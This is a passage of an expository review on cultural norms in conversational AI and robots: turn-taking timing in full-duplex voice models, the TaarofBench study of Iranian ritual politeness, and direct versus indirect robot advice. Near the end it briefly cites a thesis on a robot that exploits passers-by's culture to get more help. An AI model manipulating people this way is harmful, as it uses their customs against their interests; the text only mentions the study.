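The median response time fell from 2.7 seconds with the standard version to 1.5 with the predictive one. The share of the robot's turns that participants marked as interruptions also fell, from 16.6 to 6.9 per cent, and a shorter threshold could not have reduced both. Twenty-seven participants preferred the predictive version and nine the standard one. However, participants did not rate the standard version as significantly slower, perhaps because the robot asked most of the questions and it seemed natural for it to take time over the next one. The versions also differed in more than timing. Users could interrupt only the predictive robot, while the standard one had a red light to show when it wasn't listening. Some people liked the light because it helped them pace the conversation.

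The model that processed the audio had learned from about 1,000 hours of telephone calls between speakers in the United States. The robot picked up American timing from these recordings, without anyone specifying how long Americans pause. A developer who used the same model outside the United States would apply American timing there, even without intending to specify any timing.

### Models that listen while they speak

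Conventional voice systems either listen or speak at any given moment, while a full-duplex model does both at once. *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* (Ohashi, Iizuka et al., 2025) describes how a prominent example, the French-built Moshi, works. Moshi divides time into steps of 80 ms. At each step it takes in a slice of the user's speech and produces a slice of its own, which may be silence. It has no separate rule for when a turn has ended, so it can start its reply early, say "mm" while the user is talking, or stop when the user breaks in.

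Such a model learns its timing from recordings of people, so its timing depends on who was recorded. Ohashi and colleagues adapted Moshi to Japanese as J-Moshi, training it first on some 60,000 hours of podcasts and YouTube videos. These recordings had both voices on one track, and the software that separated them did not preserve natural overlaps. J-Moshi had to learn those from 344 hours of recordings in which each speaker had a separate track. A third of those hours were video calls in which people acted as travel agents and customers, so J-Moshi learned its conversational manners partly from role-played customer service.

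The researchers then had J-Moshi continue real conversations and measured how long the two voices overlapped. They compared the results with published figures for Moshi in English. Pauses here are silences after which the same speaker resumes speaking.

| Seconds per minute of dialogue | Overlap | Pauses |
|---|---|---|
| J-Moshi | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| Real Japanese dialogues | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| Moshi | 1.2 | 13.2 |
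| Real English dialogues | 3.3 | 6.4 |

J-Moshi overlapped about four times as much as Moshi, and more than real English speakers do. The training therefore moved the model in the right direction, but both models still overlapped less than people speaking their language and paused roughly twice as much. The two experiments were not identical, so the comparison between languages is only approximate. Even with more overlap, J-Moshi's dialogues sounded less natural than real ones, with listeners rating them 2.67 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.46 for the real dialogues.

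Some of the overlap in Japanese comes from backchannels, the short signals such as "mm" or "yeah" that listeners use to show attention without asking for a turn. Ohashi and colleagues did not count these separately, but Nakata, Saito and Saruwatari (2026) did so for podcasts in *DuplexChat* and found 5.6 per minute in Japanese and 3.1 in English. Both people were talking at once for 21 per cent of the time in Japanese and 10 per cent in English. Podcast hosts may be livelier than most people, but Dingemanse and Liesenfeld found a similar contrast between Korean and English in ordinary conversation. The most common Korean signal, "eung", made up 21 per cent of turns in their samples, compared with 8 or 9 per cent for "mhm" in English.

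Machines can easily mishandle these signals. A system that treats every sound from the user as an interruption will keep stopping mid-sentence in Japanese or Korean, and one that never makes such sounds may seem not to be listening. In older voice systems, the software that turns speech into text often missed these words altogether. Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023) tested five commercial speech recognisers on natural conversation in six languages and found very high error rates, and overlapping speech was particularly difficult.

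### English and Japanese compared

*M3-DuplexBench* (Fukuda, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested full-duplex models in both languages by playing each model one side of a recorded conversation and checking whether it spoke. A model should speak when the speaker has finished a turn, but not when the speaker is only pausing. The difference between how often it speaks in the two cases is more useful than either rate alone, because a model that always talks would respond correctly to every finished turn but interrupt every pause. The table gives percentages for four of the nine models, all from casual conversation.

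| Model | Language | Spoke after a finished turn | Spoke during a pause | Difference | Difference with the real history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | English | 73.1 | 25.5 | 47.6 | 54.0 |
| PersonaPlex | English | 89.2 | 33.3 | 55.9 | 66.9 |
| J-Moshi | Japanese | 31.5 | 22.8 | 8.7 | 26.8 |
| LLM-jp-Moshi | Japanese | 84.0 | 69.1 | 14.9 | 61.6 |

In the main test, the Japanese models could barely tell a pause from the end of a turn. J-Moshi mostly kept quiet after both, and LLM-jp-Moshi, another Japanese adaptation of Moshi, mostly spoke after both. The recorded speaker continued the original conversation whatever the model said, so the speaker might react to a remark the model had never made. In a second version, shown in the last column, the researchers supplied both sides of the real conversation up to the point where the model had to decide whether to speak. LLM-jp-Moshi then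 did better than Moshi and almost as well as PersonaPlex, an English model also based on Moshi. Much of its poor result in the main test was therefore probably due to the mismatched conversation rather than to Japanese timing.

The models also responded differently to backchannels, such as a user's "mm". PersonaPlex kept talking for an average of 4.1 seconds after a backchannel but stopped within 2.1 seconds of a real interruption, which is roughly what a person would want. J-Moshi stopped after 2.5 seconds for backchannels and 2.4 seconds for interruptions, so it hardly distinguished between them, although its average for backchannels is very uncertain. If the pattern holds, the weakness is in the Japanese model, and it would do more harm in Japanese than in English.

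None of this shows that Japanese is harder for machines. The Japanese part of the casual test lasts about an hour and involves only two models, which had far less training material than the English ones. There is even less evidence on other languages. Of the nine full-duplex benchmarks that Fukuda and colleagues compare, seven cover only English, one covers English and Chinese, and their own covers English and Japanese. They also mention a Chinese extension of one of the English tests.

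A slower model can come closer to human timing than a faster one. In casual English, Moshi-RL, a version of Moshi with further training in interaction, answered after 0.58 seconds on average, and BayLing-Duplex after 1.67 seconds. But BayLing-Duplex was slightly closer to the moment when the person in the recording had answered, with an average error of 1.42 seconds, compared with 1.47 for Moshi-RL.

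### When silence is the right response

Most of these tests assume that a finished turn calls for a prompt reply. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, argue that this depends on what the speaker wants. A woman who asks "What time does the train leave?" wants an answer at once, but she may not want one when she asks "What was I thinking when I took this job?" A man who trails off in the middle of a story may be looking for a word, and an "mm" before he has finished can help him continue.

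Their benchmark, TACT, contains 9,728 moments from recorded conversations. At least three people judged what the speaker wanted at each moment: an immediate answer, a considered one, no answer to a rhetorical question, time to go on, a sign of attention, or nothing because the speaker had abandoned the thought. A language model's judgement also counted for a little. The timing score then compares the system with the range of human responses to that kind of turn. Let P(t) be the share of people who would have started to respond by time t, and let S(t) be 0 until the system starts to speak and 1 afterwards. In simplified form,

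score = 1 − average of (P(t) − S(t))²

The full version gives some moments more weight than others. For an invented example, take three moments, at 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds. Suppose that by then 70, 90 and 95 per cent of people have answered a real question, but only 2, 5 and 10 per cent have responded to a rhetorical one. A system that starts speaking after 0.3 seconds scores

real question: 1 − (0.30² + 0.10² + 0.05²) / 3 = 0.97
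rhetorical question: 1 − (0.98² + 0.95² + 0.90²) / 3 = 0.11

If it says nothing, it scores 0.27 on the real question and over 0.99 on the rhetorical one.

The overall score also covers response length and disruptive overlap. Shamsaie and Modarressi tested eleven systems, including current commercial ones. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 did best with 0.47, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 0.46 with more thinking time and 0.44 with less. People scored 0.86. Moshi ranked tenth, though it came second under an older method that rewards quick replies.

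The systems' main fault was replying when people would have stayed silent. People responded within a second to 78 per cent of the turns that called for an immediate answer, but to only 7 per cent of rhetorical questions. They stayed silent after 74 per cent of rhetorical questions, while the best commercial system did so after 24 per cent. When a speaker invited a sign of attention, people gave one while the speaker was still talking in 63 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent for PersonaPlex and fewer than 6 per cent for every other system. Where a person would make a sound lasting about a second, the typical system talked for more than eight seconds.

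The case for judging silence by the speaker's intent is convincing. Scores based on intent also matched listeners' ratings much better than the older method's scores did (a correlation of 0.81 against 0.46). But somebody has to decide what the speaker wanted, and the human judges did not always agree.

Timing also differs between individuals. Shamsaie and Modarressi gave the systems a profile of each speaker's habits, such as typical pause length, then swapped it for the profile of someone with opposite habits. The systems' timing hardly changed, whereas people's timing clearly varies with the person they are talking to. A user who pauses a lot might find an assistant that adapts to them more useful than one tuned to a national average.

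TACT also reflects a local norm, because its data on human timing come from conversations in English. The best system scored 0.07 lower with speakers of Indian English than with North Americans, while people did about equally well with every group. For turns that call for an immediate answer, the human curve averages 400 ms, compared with the Japanese average of 7 ms. Part of that gap must come from differences in how the questions were chosen and timed. Even so, a developer who trained an assistant for Japan on the unchanged English curve would probably teach it to answer too late. Shamsaie and Modarressi have released their procedure so that others can fit the curves to conversations in other languages.

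## Ritual refusal in Iran: the taarof tests

In Iran, refusing an offer can be a polite first step toward accepting it, and people also make offers that they expect others to decline. At the end of a ride, a taxi driver may say "Be my guest this time." He still expects his fare, so a visitor who thanks him and gets out has made a mistake. An Iranian passenger would say she couldn't possibly accept, and pay.

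Iranians call this system of ritual politeness taarof. It covers offers, invitations, gifts, compliments, requests and the order in which people sit down or go through a door. People often say something different from what they mean, but an Iranian listener usually understands the intended meaning.

*We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) uses a taxi ride to introduce TaarofBench, a test of whether language models can follow the norms of taarof. It distinguishes three stages. The driver initiates taarof by offering a free ride he doesn't expect the passenger to accept. She has to recognise the offer as ritual, although a generous friend might use the same words and mean them. Then she reciprocates by insisting on paying, and he may refuse once or twice more before he takes the money. If she doesn't recognise the ritual, she rides for free. She can also recognise it and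 still ignore the courtesy, by silently leaving the fare on the seat.

Refusing is sometimes rude. In one scenario, an employee brings a traditional tea from their own culture to a meeting and offers some to the chief executive, who should accept because declining could seem disrespectful. In another, a board member offers a chief executive a glass of water during a break, and the executive should decline at first. Presumably this is because the tea is a personal gift, while fetching the water puts the other person to some trouble. The right response can also change when an offer is repeated. A guest who has already turned down chocolate a couple of times should take a piece after hearing "I won't take no for an answer", even without meaning to eat it. One non-Iranian participant in the study refused again, answering, "Excuse me? I said no!"

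A value survey could ask about some of taarof, since Iranians have a name for it and can state a few of its rules. Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat (2026), in *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models*, give one that any Iranian child knows: a guest refuses food twice and accepts the third offer. But a researcher who collected only such rules would misjudge the example of the employee's tea, because people who can state a rule still need to see the case before they know whether it applies.

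### Scenarios with an expected reply

Sadr and colleagues identified 30 types of taarof in 15 academic and cultural sources and wrote scenarios based on these types. GPT-4 then produced two variations of each scenario, bringing the total to 450. Five native speakers reviewed the results. The scenarios cover 12 topics, such as gifts, payment and compliments. Seventy per cent call for taarof and the rest call for a direct reply.

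Each scenario has a setting, a role for the user, a role for the model, some background, an opening line and an expected reply. In one, the setting is an office in Iran, the user is the boss and the model is an employee. The boss gets up to pour some coffee and asks, "Do you want some coffee?" The employee is expected to decline at first. The prompt includes everything except the expected reply, and the model writes only the next line.

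GPT-4 also served as the judge. It received the scenario, the reply and the expectation, and answered yes or no to whether the reply met that expectation. The researchers labelled 50 replies themselves, and their labels matched GPT-4's on 47 (94 per cent). Judging requires no knowledge of Iranian manners, because it only involves comparing a reply with a written standard. The agreement rate therefore doesn't measure whether the standard is right.

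For comparison, 33 people answered 30 of the scenarios. Eleven were native Persian speakers, eleven were not Iranian, and eleven were heritage speakers, who typically learn a language at home in a country where most people speak another. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian text.

| Percentage of replies that met the expectation | Taarof expected | Direct reply expected |
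|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
| Five models | 34 to 42 | 76 to 93 |

The models did about as well as people who had not grown up with taarof. Their high scores in the last column are weak evidence that they know about Iran, because a model that takes every offer at face value will get most of those scenarios right. The non-Iranians agreed with one another about 76 per cent of the time, so they seem to have followed a shared norm of their own, to accept a kind offer and say thank you, rather than guessing.

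With eleven people in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between native speakers and non-Iranians is too large to be explained by a few unusual participants. Native speakers also departed from the expected reply almost one time in five. Some may have made mistakes, but the written expectations may also be too strict. Several come from the *Cultural Atlas*, an Australian guide that explains other countries' customs to outsiders, and from studies of Iranians who had moved to Canada or Australia. Practice in Iran may differ, and a young woman in Tehran might well take the coffee. Sadr and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark reflects the norms at one moment and that practice changes.

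The models did best on gifts, perhaps because refusing a gift at first is also customary in Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette and so appears more often in training text. They did worst on requests and compliments, where Persian speakers are expected to be indirect or to play down their own merits.

### What Persian prompts brought out

When the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, every model improved where taarof was expected. GPT-4o gained 33.1 percentage points, DeepSeek V3 32.0, Claude 3.5 Haiku 25.2, Llama 3 12.8 and Dorna 11.0. DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6 to 68.6 per cent, above the heritage speakers' score, although they had answered in the standard condition. The larger models had evidently learned much more about taarof than their English replies showed.

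The researchers also removed the words "in Iran" from the English scenarios. This hardly changed the scores of the three larger models, so they had probably made little use of the country. Llama 3 lost 11.7 points and Dorna 4.5. An Iranian who wrote to one of the larger models in English might therefore have received replies that followed English speakers' manners, even if she mentioned where she lived.

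Using GPT-4 as the judge adds some uncertainty to these results. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that models refusing harmful requests in Farsi (Persian) often began with an explanation or offered an alternative without plainly refusing. The judge model in that study missed refusals unless they came at the very start of the response. If GPT-4 had the same difficulty with indirect replies in Persian, it would have marked some good replies as failures, and the true gains would be larger than reported.

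### Polite replies that break the norm

Developers might hope that a general politeness score would catch these mistakes. Sadr and colleagues tried this with Polite-Guard, a classifier from Intel that sorts text into four classes of politeness. It rated 84.5 per cent of Llama 3's replies "polite" or "somewhat polite", but only 41.7 per cent met the taarof expectation. Even if every reply that met the expectation also passed the classifier, the share of replies that were polite and wrong would be at least

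84.5 − 41.7 = 42.8 per cent

At least half of the replies that passed therefore broke the norm. In one, a co-worker offers to share some lunch, and Llama 3 thanks him, says it would love to try some and asks what there is. The wording is friendly, but the mistake is accepting, and a classifier that looks at wording has no basis for marking that down. The same reply would be a good answer to the employee with the traditional tea, so grading it correctly requires knowing who offered what to whom. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also describes a disconnect between surface politeness and cultural appropriateness. If developers used a score like Polite-Guard's in training, they would reward the model for accepting more warmly.

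A reply can also pass TaarofBench's yes-or-no judgement even though an Iranian might find it odd or offensive. The researchers made 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in the gender of the people involved. GPT-4o met the expectation in 43.6 per cent of cases when the user was a woman and 30.9 per cent when the user was a man. The figures for Claude 3.5 Haiku were 46.4 and 32.7 per cent.

The replies suggest why. When a woman offers to pay for dinner, GPT-4o insists on paying, as taarof requires, but explains that the man customarily covers the meal, although nobody had told it that it was playing a man. In another scenario, a woman offers a co-worker some of her lunch, and GPT-4o declines because sharing food would be inappropriate "given our genders". Declining at first is correct, but the reason could easily insult her. Sadr and colleagues cite research suggesting that Iranians do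 use more taarof with women, so part of the asymmetry may reflect practice. However, the expected reply was the same for both genders in every pair, and some non-Iranian participants reasoned from the same stereotypes. An evaluation that recorded the reason as well as the refusal would distinguish taarof from gender stereotyping.

### Training a model to refuse first

The researchers then tried to teach Llama 3 taarof in two ways, using 532 labelled examples. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a scenario with a good reply and adjusts it to make that reply more likely. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses a good and a bad reply to the same scenario, and shifts the model towards the good one and away from the bad one, relative to where it started. For each pair, training tries to reduce

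loss = −log σ(β × [log(new ÷ old chance of the good reply) − log(new ÷ old chance of the bad reply)])

Here σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a weight the developer chooses. As an invented example, suppose training raises the chance of declining the coffee from 10 to 20 per cent and lowers the chance of accepting at once from 40 to 20 per cent. The bracket is then log 2 − log 0.5 = 1.39, and with β set to 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22.

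On 105 test scenarios not used in training, DPO raised accuracy where taarof was expected from 37.2 to 79.5 per cent, close to the native speakers' 81.8. Supervised fine-tuning raised it to 59.0. Where a direct reply was expected, DPO raised accuracy from 63.0 to 70.4 per cent and supervised fine-tuning raised it to 77.8, so neither method taught the model to refuse everything.

These are large gains from little data, but the near-native performance looks partly like luck. The percentages imply that 78 of the test scenarios called for taarof and 27 did not. Because GPT-4 had made two variations of each original, the 27 come from only about nine different scenes, and DPO's improvement on them amounts to two replies. DPO also did better on the test scenarios that called for taarof than on those it had trained on (68.4 per cent), which is unusual and suggests that the test set happened to suit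 it. Supervised fine-tuning did better on its training scenarios (93.5 per cent), as is more common, so it had apparently learned many of the scenes without learning the norm behind them.

GPT-4 was also used for too many parts of the study. It wrote the variations, supplied some of the good and bad replies, judged the others and graded the test. A model trained this way may learn what GPT-4 accepts as taarof, which could differ from what an Iranian would accept. In one reply that passed, the trained model is at a cinema with a friend who offers to buy the popcorn. It rightly insists on paying but adds, "You're a guest in our home," which makes no sense at a cinema.

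Some failures are also debatable. In one test, a boss suggests sushi to an employee who is allergic to seafood. The trained model agreed but said it would choose a restaurant without seafood, and the researchers counted this as wrong because an employee should not mention dietary needs at first. Perhaps many Iranians would keep quiet about a dislike of fish, but an allergy can be dangerous, and a developer should hesitate before training an assistant to treat silence about one as good manners.

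Putting worked examples in the prompt was much cheaper than supervised fine-tuning and did nearly as well. With twelve examples, one for each topic, Llama 3 reached 57.6 per cent without any training, getting about one scenario fewer right than with supervised fine-tuning. For a single well-described norm, a developer could reasonably start with examples and train only if those don't work well enough.

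Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, trained models on a much larger set of norms, with 31,060 pairs of preferred and discouraged behaviour from 22 Arab countries. No method was always best. On a model judge's ratings of cultural appropriateness in English, from 1 to 5, DPO raised Jais, a model specialised in Arabic, from 3.41 to 4.33. KTO, a related method that needs only single replies marked good or bad, left Jais at 3.42. With Llama 3.1 8B, KTO scored slightly higher than DPO (3.95 against 3.78). Liang and colleagues also started from written sources, including travel blogs and embassies' advice, but had two or three people per country, nearly all of them residents, check the test data. These annotators rejected about 15 per cent of the candidates collected in English, which suggests how much error written sources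 can contain.

### Newer models and Persian training

The five models in TaarofBench date from 2024, so their scores are out of date. Nobody seems to have published a retest on 2026 models, and the closest evidence is mixed.

In the test by Liang and colleagues, large recent models scored well without any special training. For cultural appropriateness in English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash received 4.80 out of 5 and Claude Sonnet 4 received 4.91, both higher than every small model the researchers trained. Arab etiquette, like Iran's, calls for refusing some offers at first. Current models would probably do much better on TaarofBench than those of 2024, but high marks for appropriateness from a model judge don't establish that these models would refuse the coffee.

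Recent models can also write down norms for other models to use. In *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), one model stated which norms apply to a situation and a second, small model wrote the reply. On 483 cultural questions, the small model alone mentioned at least one of the relevant norms in 52.4 per cent of its replies. This rose to 76.8 per cent with norms from a model trained to write them, and to 84.3 per cent with norms from Claude Opus 5.5, which had no such training. Because the norms are written down, people can read and correct them before anyone relies on them.

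But mentioning a norm is useful mainly in advice. A traveller who asks about Iranian taxis needs to know that the driver's offer is a ritual, but a guest who tells her host that custom requires her to decline the tea at first spoils the ritual by explaining it. A model that passes this test could still fail TaarofBench, which requires the refusal itself.

In 2026 tests by Sakhaeirad and colleagues, seven small open models did badly on DivanBench, which covers 81 Persian customs, superstitions and points of etiquette. Each has a scene in which people follow the custom and another in which they break it, and the model must say whether they acted according to tradition. In one pair, an elderly aunt enters the room and the younger relatives either stand up or greet her warmly from their seats. Six of the seven models approved correct behaviour more reliably than they rejected violations. Qwen2-7B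 recognised 84 per cent of the correct scenes but only 19 per cent of the violations, so it mostly answered yes. According to the researchers, models approved both a guest who refuses twice and one who accepts immediately.

Extra training on Persian text did not help. Llama 3.1 8B got 63 per cent of the correct scenes and 73 per cent of the violations right, an average of 68. Dorna2, its Persian version, got 91 and 30 per cent, an average of 60.5. A model that approved every scene would average 50. The training had mainly made the model more likely to approve. The researchers suggest this is because Persian texts mostly mention customs approvingly, which seems plausible, but they did not test it. *TARAZ* (2026) tested 15 models with short questions about Persian culture, and those fine-tuned on Persian also lagged far behind. A developer can't count on more Persian text to teach a model taarof,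 though a large model may already have learned a good deal about it that shows when someone writes to it in Persian.

TaarofBench could borrow the paired scenes. It includes cases where refusal is wrong, but most differ from the others in many ways. If the same boss offered the same coffee, first in passing and then for the third time, a model could answer both correctly only by using the one detail that differs. This would also help with the benchmark's most serious simplification, which is that it grades a single reply even though taarof is an exchange. A model that declined the coffee five times in a row would pass on its first reply, and the benchmark would miss its failure to accept later.

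*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects that one set of politeness rituals is too narrow to measure cultural alignment. It is too narrow to measure how well a model knows Iran, but a broader score could hide this kind of failure in an average. A developer who wants to fix the failure needs to know that the model accepted the free ride.

### Performing taarof or only recognising it

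In TaarofBench the model always plays a person, such as an employee, a neighbour or a grandchild. This tests whether it can write what an Iranian would say, a skill it needs to translate a negotiation or draft a reply to an aunt's invitation. The benchmark doesn't test how an assistant should behave as itself, or show whether people want human manners from a machine at all.

The case for recognizing taarof is strong in either role. Suppose an assistant offers to rewrite a letter and an Iranian user says that she doesn't want to be any trouble. She may mean no or be waiting for a second offer. If the assistant always takes her at her word, she may go without help she wanted, but if it keeps insisting, it overrides people who meant what they said. According to a study that Sadr and colleagues used as a source, Persian speakers sometimes set the ritual aside at the start to invite a sincere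 answer. An assistant could do the same by saying once that the rewrite is no trouble and that she should feel free to say no.

Performing taarof is riskier, because some of its offers are not sincere. A taxi company's chatbot that told a customer to be its guest would either mislead the customer or give away the ride. Playing down a compliment carries neither risk. Sadr and colleagues warn that systems which adapt to a user's perceived background could treat people unequally, and they recommend letting users control the adaptation. User control seems right for taarof in particular, since an Iranian may enjoy taarof with her aunt but find it tiresome in software.

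An assistant does refuse on its own behalf when it turns down a request. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that models were explicit in 90 per cent of their refusals, never hedged, and gave a softening explanation first in only 3 per cent. The multilingual study found that refusals in Farsi were often indirect, and its researchers suggest that a flat refusal might seem impolite to Farsi speakers. The softer form suits the language, but users who are used to ritual refusals may take it as an invitation to ask again. An assistant could explain first, as Farsi speakers might prefer, and then say clearly that it won't do what the user asked.

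## Direct and indirect advice from robots

A user may respond to a softened refusal by asking again, but may not notice softened advice at all. Suppose a household robot sees an elderly man about to carry laundry down a dark staircase. It could tell him, "Turn on the light before you go down," or remark, "It's rather dark on those stairs." The recommendation is the same, but he has to infer it from the second version.

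Direct advice names the action the listener should take, while indirect advice leaves the listener to infer it, usually from a hint, a question or a comment on the situation. Many sentences fall in between, such as "You might like to turn on the light," which names the action but presents it as an option. *Investigating Politeness Strategies and their Persuasiveness for a REA*, a paper on robot companions for older people, lists suggestions, hints and proposals as alternatives to commands.

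A researcher could ask the man in a value survey whether he likes frank advice, but would have to see whether he turns on the light to find out whether a hint works on him.

### High-context communication and its critics

Robot researchers often explain differences in directness with another of Edward Hall's ideas. In *Beyond Culture* (1976), he called communication high-context when most of the meaning is in the setting and what people already know about each other, and low-context when most of it is in the words. A wife's glance at the light switch as her husband picks up the basket is high-context communication. Hall placed China and Japan towards the high-context end, and Germany and the United States towards the low-context end.

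Hall never explained how he had measured the countries. Peter Cardon's *A Critique of Hall's Contexting Model* (2008) reviewed 224 articles on business and technical communication and found that researchers often cited the model but rarely tested it. When they did test it, they found particularly weak support for its claims about directness.

The idea also fits relationships better than nations, since a long-married couple in any country can say a lot with a glance. And the usual contrast between East and West hides differences within each region. Fischer and Depka Prondzinska (2020) found systematic differences between Danish, German and English in how people deliver bad news, and between Danish, German and Polish in how they give feedback. So a developer can't infer much about how to advise a user just from knowing that she comes from a "low-context country".

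### Three experiments

The terms used in the robot studies, implicit and explicit, correspond roughly to indirect and direct. Rau, Li and Li (2009) gave 16 Chinese and 16 German students recommendations from a robot built of Lego parts, and varied its style and the language it spoke. According to *Social Robots on a Global Stage*, a review of 50 studies (Lim, Rooksby and Cross, 2020), the Chinese students liked the implicit style better than the German students did, and rated the robots as more likeable, trustworthy and credible. They were also more likely to accept implicit recommendations.

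Those results don't show whether the style of the advice made the difference. If the Chinese students liked the robots more, they might have accepted more advice of any kind. To rule that out, researchers have to compare implicit with explicit advice within each country.

*When in Rome* (Wang, Rau and colleagues, 2010) compared implicit and explicit advice on a larger scale. In the study, 320 students in China and the United States worked in 160 teams with a robot that gave its recommendations in one of the two styles. The main outcome was behavioural, namely how far people changed their decisions after the robot's advice. Implicit advice worked better with the Chinese participants and explicit advice with the Americans. However, the Chinese participants had more negative attitudes to robots and relied less on the advice in either style.

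An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose that Chinese teams change 4 decisions in 10 after implicit advice and 3 after explicit advice, while American teams change 5 and 6. Matching the style to the country gains one decision in each:

China: 4 − 3 = 1
United States: 6 − 5 = 1

Yet the well-matched robot in China changes fewer decisions than the badly matched one in the United States. Given these figures, developers who want Chinese users to take a robot's good advice might gain more by finding out why those users distrust it than by rewording the advice.

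The study is not tiny, with about 40 teams for each combination of country and style if the researchers divided them evenly, but it is still one experiment with students in their early twenties. *Responsiveness to robots* (Wang, Rau and colleagues, 2009), an earlier experiment with only Chinese participants, also found them more responsive to implicit robots, but it came from the same team, and Rau worked on all three studies. The findings on attitudes also conflict. The Chinese students rated the robots more favourably than the Germans did in one study and had a lower opinion of robots than the Americans did in another.

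Sanoubari and Young (2018), in *Explicit, Neutral, or Implicit*, asked for opinions only. They recruited Indian and American participants online, showed them a short video of three humanoid robots interacting, and asked how suitable the robots seemed for a range of tasks. Culture was associated with the preferred style for one task, the care of older adults. That is weak evidence, because a range of tasks gives chance several opportunities. With five independent comparisons and no real differences, the probability that at least one passes the usual 5 per cent test is

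1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23

The preference may be real, but these viewers weren't receiving any care. An older woman who needs to take her tablets by noon may want something different from a robot than a stranger who watches it for a minute on a screen.

### Watching advice and receiving it

An American experiment suggests that it matters whether a robot gives advice directly or indirectly. In *Let Me Tell You!*, Strait, Canning and Scheutz had robots explain to people how to draw simple objects. In the direct version, the robot told them to sketch a vertical oval for a koala's nose. In the indirect version, it began with "Great!" and invited them to sketch the oval together. Of the 45 participants, 15 watched videos of someone else following the instructions, 15 drew with a robot in the room, and 15 drew with one on a screen.

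Twelve of the 15 viewers preferred the indirect robot. In each group that did the drawing, nine out of 15 preferred the direct one. That is close to an even split, so the experiment doesn't show that people who draw prefer direct advice, but they didn't share the viewers' clear preference for the indirect robot. Indirect wording made the robot more likeable overall, but only the viewers rated the indirect robot as more considerate. Perhaps people who are drawing mostly want to know where to put each part of the picture.

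The experiment didn't compare cultures, and its indirect version combined praise, softened wording and "let's", so the results can't show which of these mattered. The experiment still casts doubt on whether video studies can show how a robot should talk to the people it is helping.

Ratings can also differ between countries in ways that don't predict compliance. Lim and colleagues describe a study by Andrist and colleagues with 48 Americans and 48 Lebanese. The Lebanese participants were more likely than the Americans to follow robots that spoke with rhetorical skill, while the Americans were more likely to follow robots that knew a lot but spoke plainly. The Americans found the robots more credible and sociable overall, but a developer couldn't tell from those ratings alone which style to use in each country.

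Compliance isn't a perfect measure either. Wang and colleagues measured whether people changed their minds, but changing their minds helps them only if the robot was right. A style that makes good advice more persuasive will do the same for bad advice or a sales pitch. *A Machiavellian robot in the wild*, a University of Manitoba thesis, explores this possibility with a robot that exploits the culture of passers-by to get more help from them. Developers who adapt a robot's manners should also check whether people still reject its advice when the advice is wrong.

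Lim and colleagues criticize the low statistical power and inconsistent methods throughout this research. The three experiments are also old, and nobody seems to have repeated them on a larger scale or with a robot that runs on a language model. Researchers have recently tested whether language models can identify which style suits which country.

### Six situations, eight relationships, eight countries

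In *Culturally-Aware Conversations*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark in which directness depends on more than nationality. With four professors who study culture, they chose six situations in which they expected a good reply to differ between cultures, such as giving critical feedback and offering food, where some cultures expect a ritual refusal. Each situation has its own scale, such as direct to indirect or proud to ashamed. They paired each situation with eight relationships, including husband and wife, boss and employee, and neighbours, to make 48 conversations.

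OpenAI's o3 model wrote an opening line and five replies for each conversation, and the researchers checked them all and edited about 30. In one conversation, an employee asks what the boss thinks of some slides. The boss's replies range from suggesting that the slides might benefit from less text to calling them horrible and demanding that they be revised at once. Three people from each of eight countries then chose the reply that best suited the culture they had grown up in.

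The relationship often mattered as much as the country. Indian raters expected more gratitude at work than within the family, where people are more likely to take help for granted. Three raters are too few to represent India, but their answers suggest that a robot shouldn't have a single "Indian" setting.

Havaldar and colleagues didn't want to impose one correct answer, so they accepted a range of replies around the raters' average:

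range = average ± 0.674 × standard deviation

They then rounded both ends to whole replies. The table applies this rule to invented ratings.

| Replies the three raters chose | Replies accepted | Correct by random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 20% |
| 2, 2, 3 | 2 and 3 | 40% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 to 3 | 60% |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2 to 4 | 60% |

Accepting a range is sensible, but the test gets easier to pass when the raters disagree. In the last row, the test also accepts two replies that no rater chose and rejects two that at least one rater chose.

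Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored an average of 64 per cent for the United States and the Netherlands, 52 for Japan and 49 for India. Havaldar and colleagues conclude that models do best with Western norms. They may be right, and *Agentic Large Language Models* also describes a tendency in systems trained mainly on English to default to direct, Anglophone politeness. But Havaldar and colleagues give no score for random guessing, which could differ by country. The gap between the United States and India is about seven conversations out of 48, and some of it could be because the Indian raters agreed with one another more.

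The benchmark also tests less than its name suggests. Havaldar and colleagues argue that evaluations should use natural dialogue, but their prompt names the country and asks only for a number from 1 to 5. As with multiple-choice questions about values, a model that picks the right reply may not write one itself.

### When the advice is a warning

If the man on the stairs misses the hint about the light, he may fall. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how often hints fail and how much harm a failure does. As an invented example, suppose that a direct warning annoys 30 people in 100 and a hint annoys 5, but that 10 more people miss the hint. The hint then spares 25 people some annoyance at the price of 10 missed warnings, so the direct warning is better whenever a missed warning is more than

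25 / 10 = 2.5

times as bad as an annoyed listener. For a draughty window it may not be, but for a dark staircase it obviously is.

In January 1982, during Air Florida Flight 90's take-off from Washington, the first officer noticed that the engine readings looked wrong and said, "That don't seem right, does it?" The captain carried on, the aircraft hit a bridge, and 78 people died. Both men were American, so people from supposedly low-context countries can also hint at danger rather than state it. Deference to a superior may explain such hints better than nationality.

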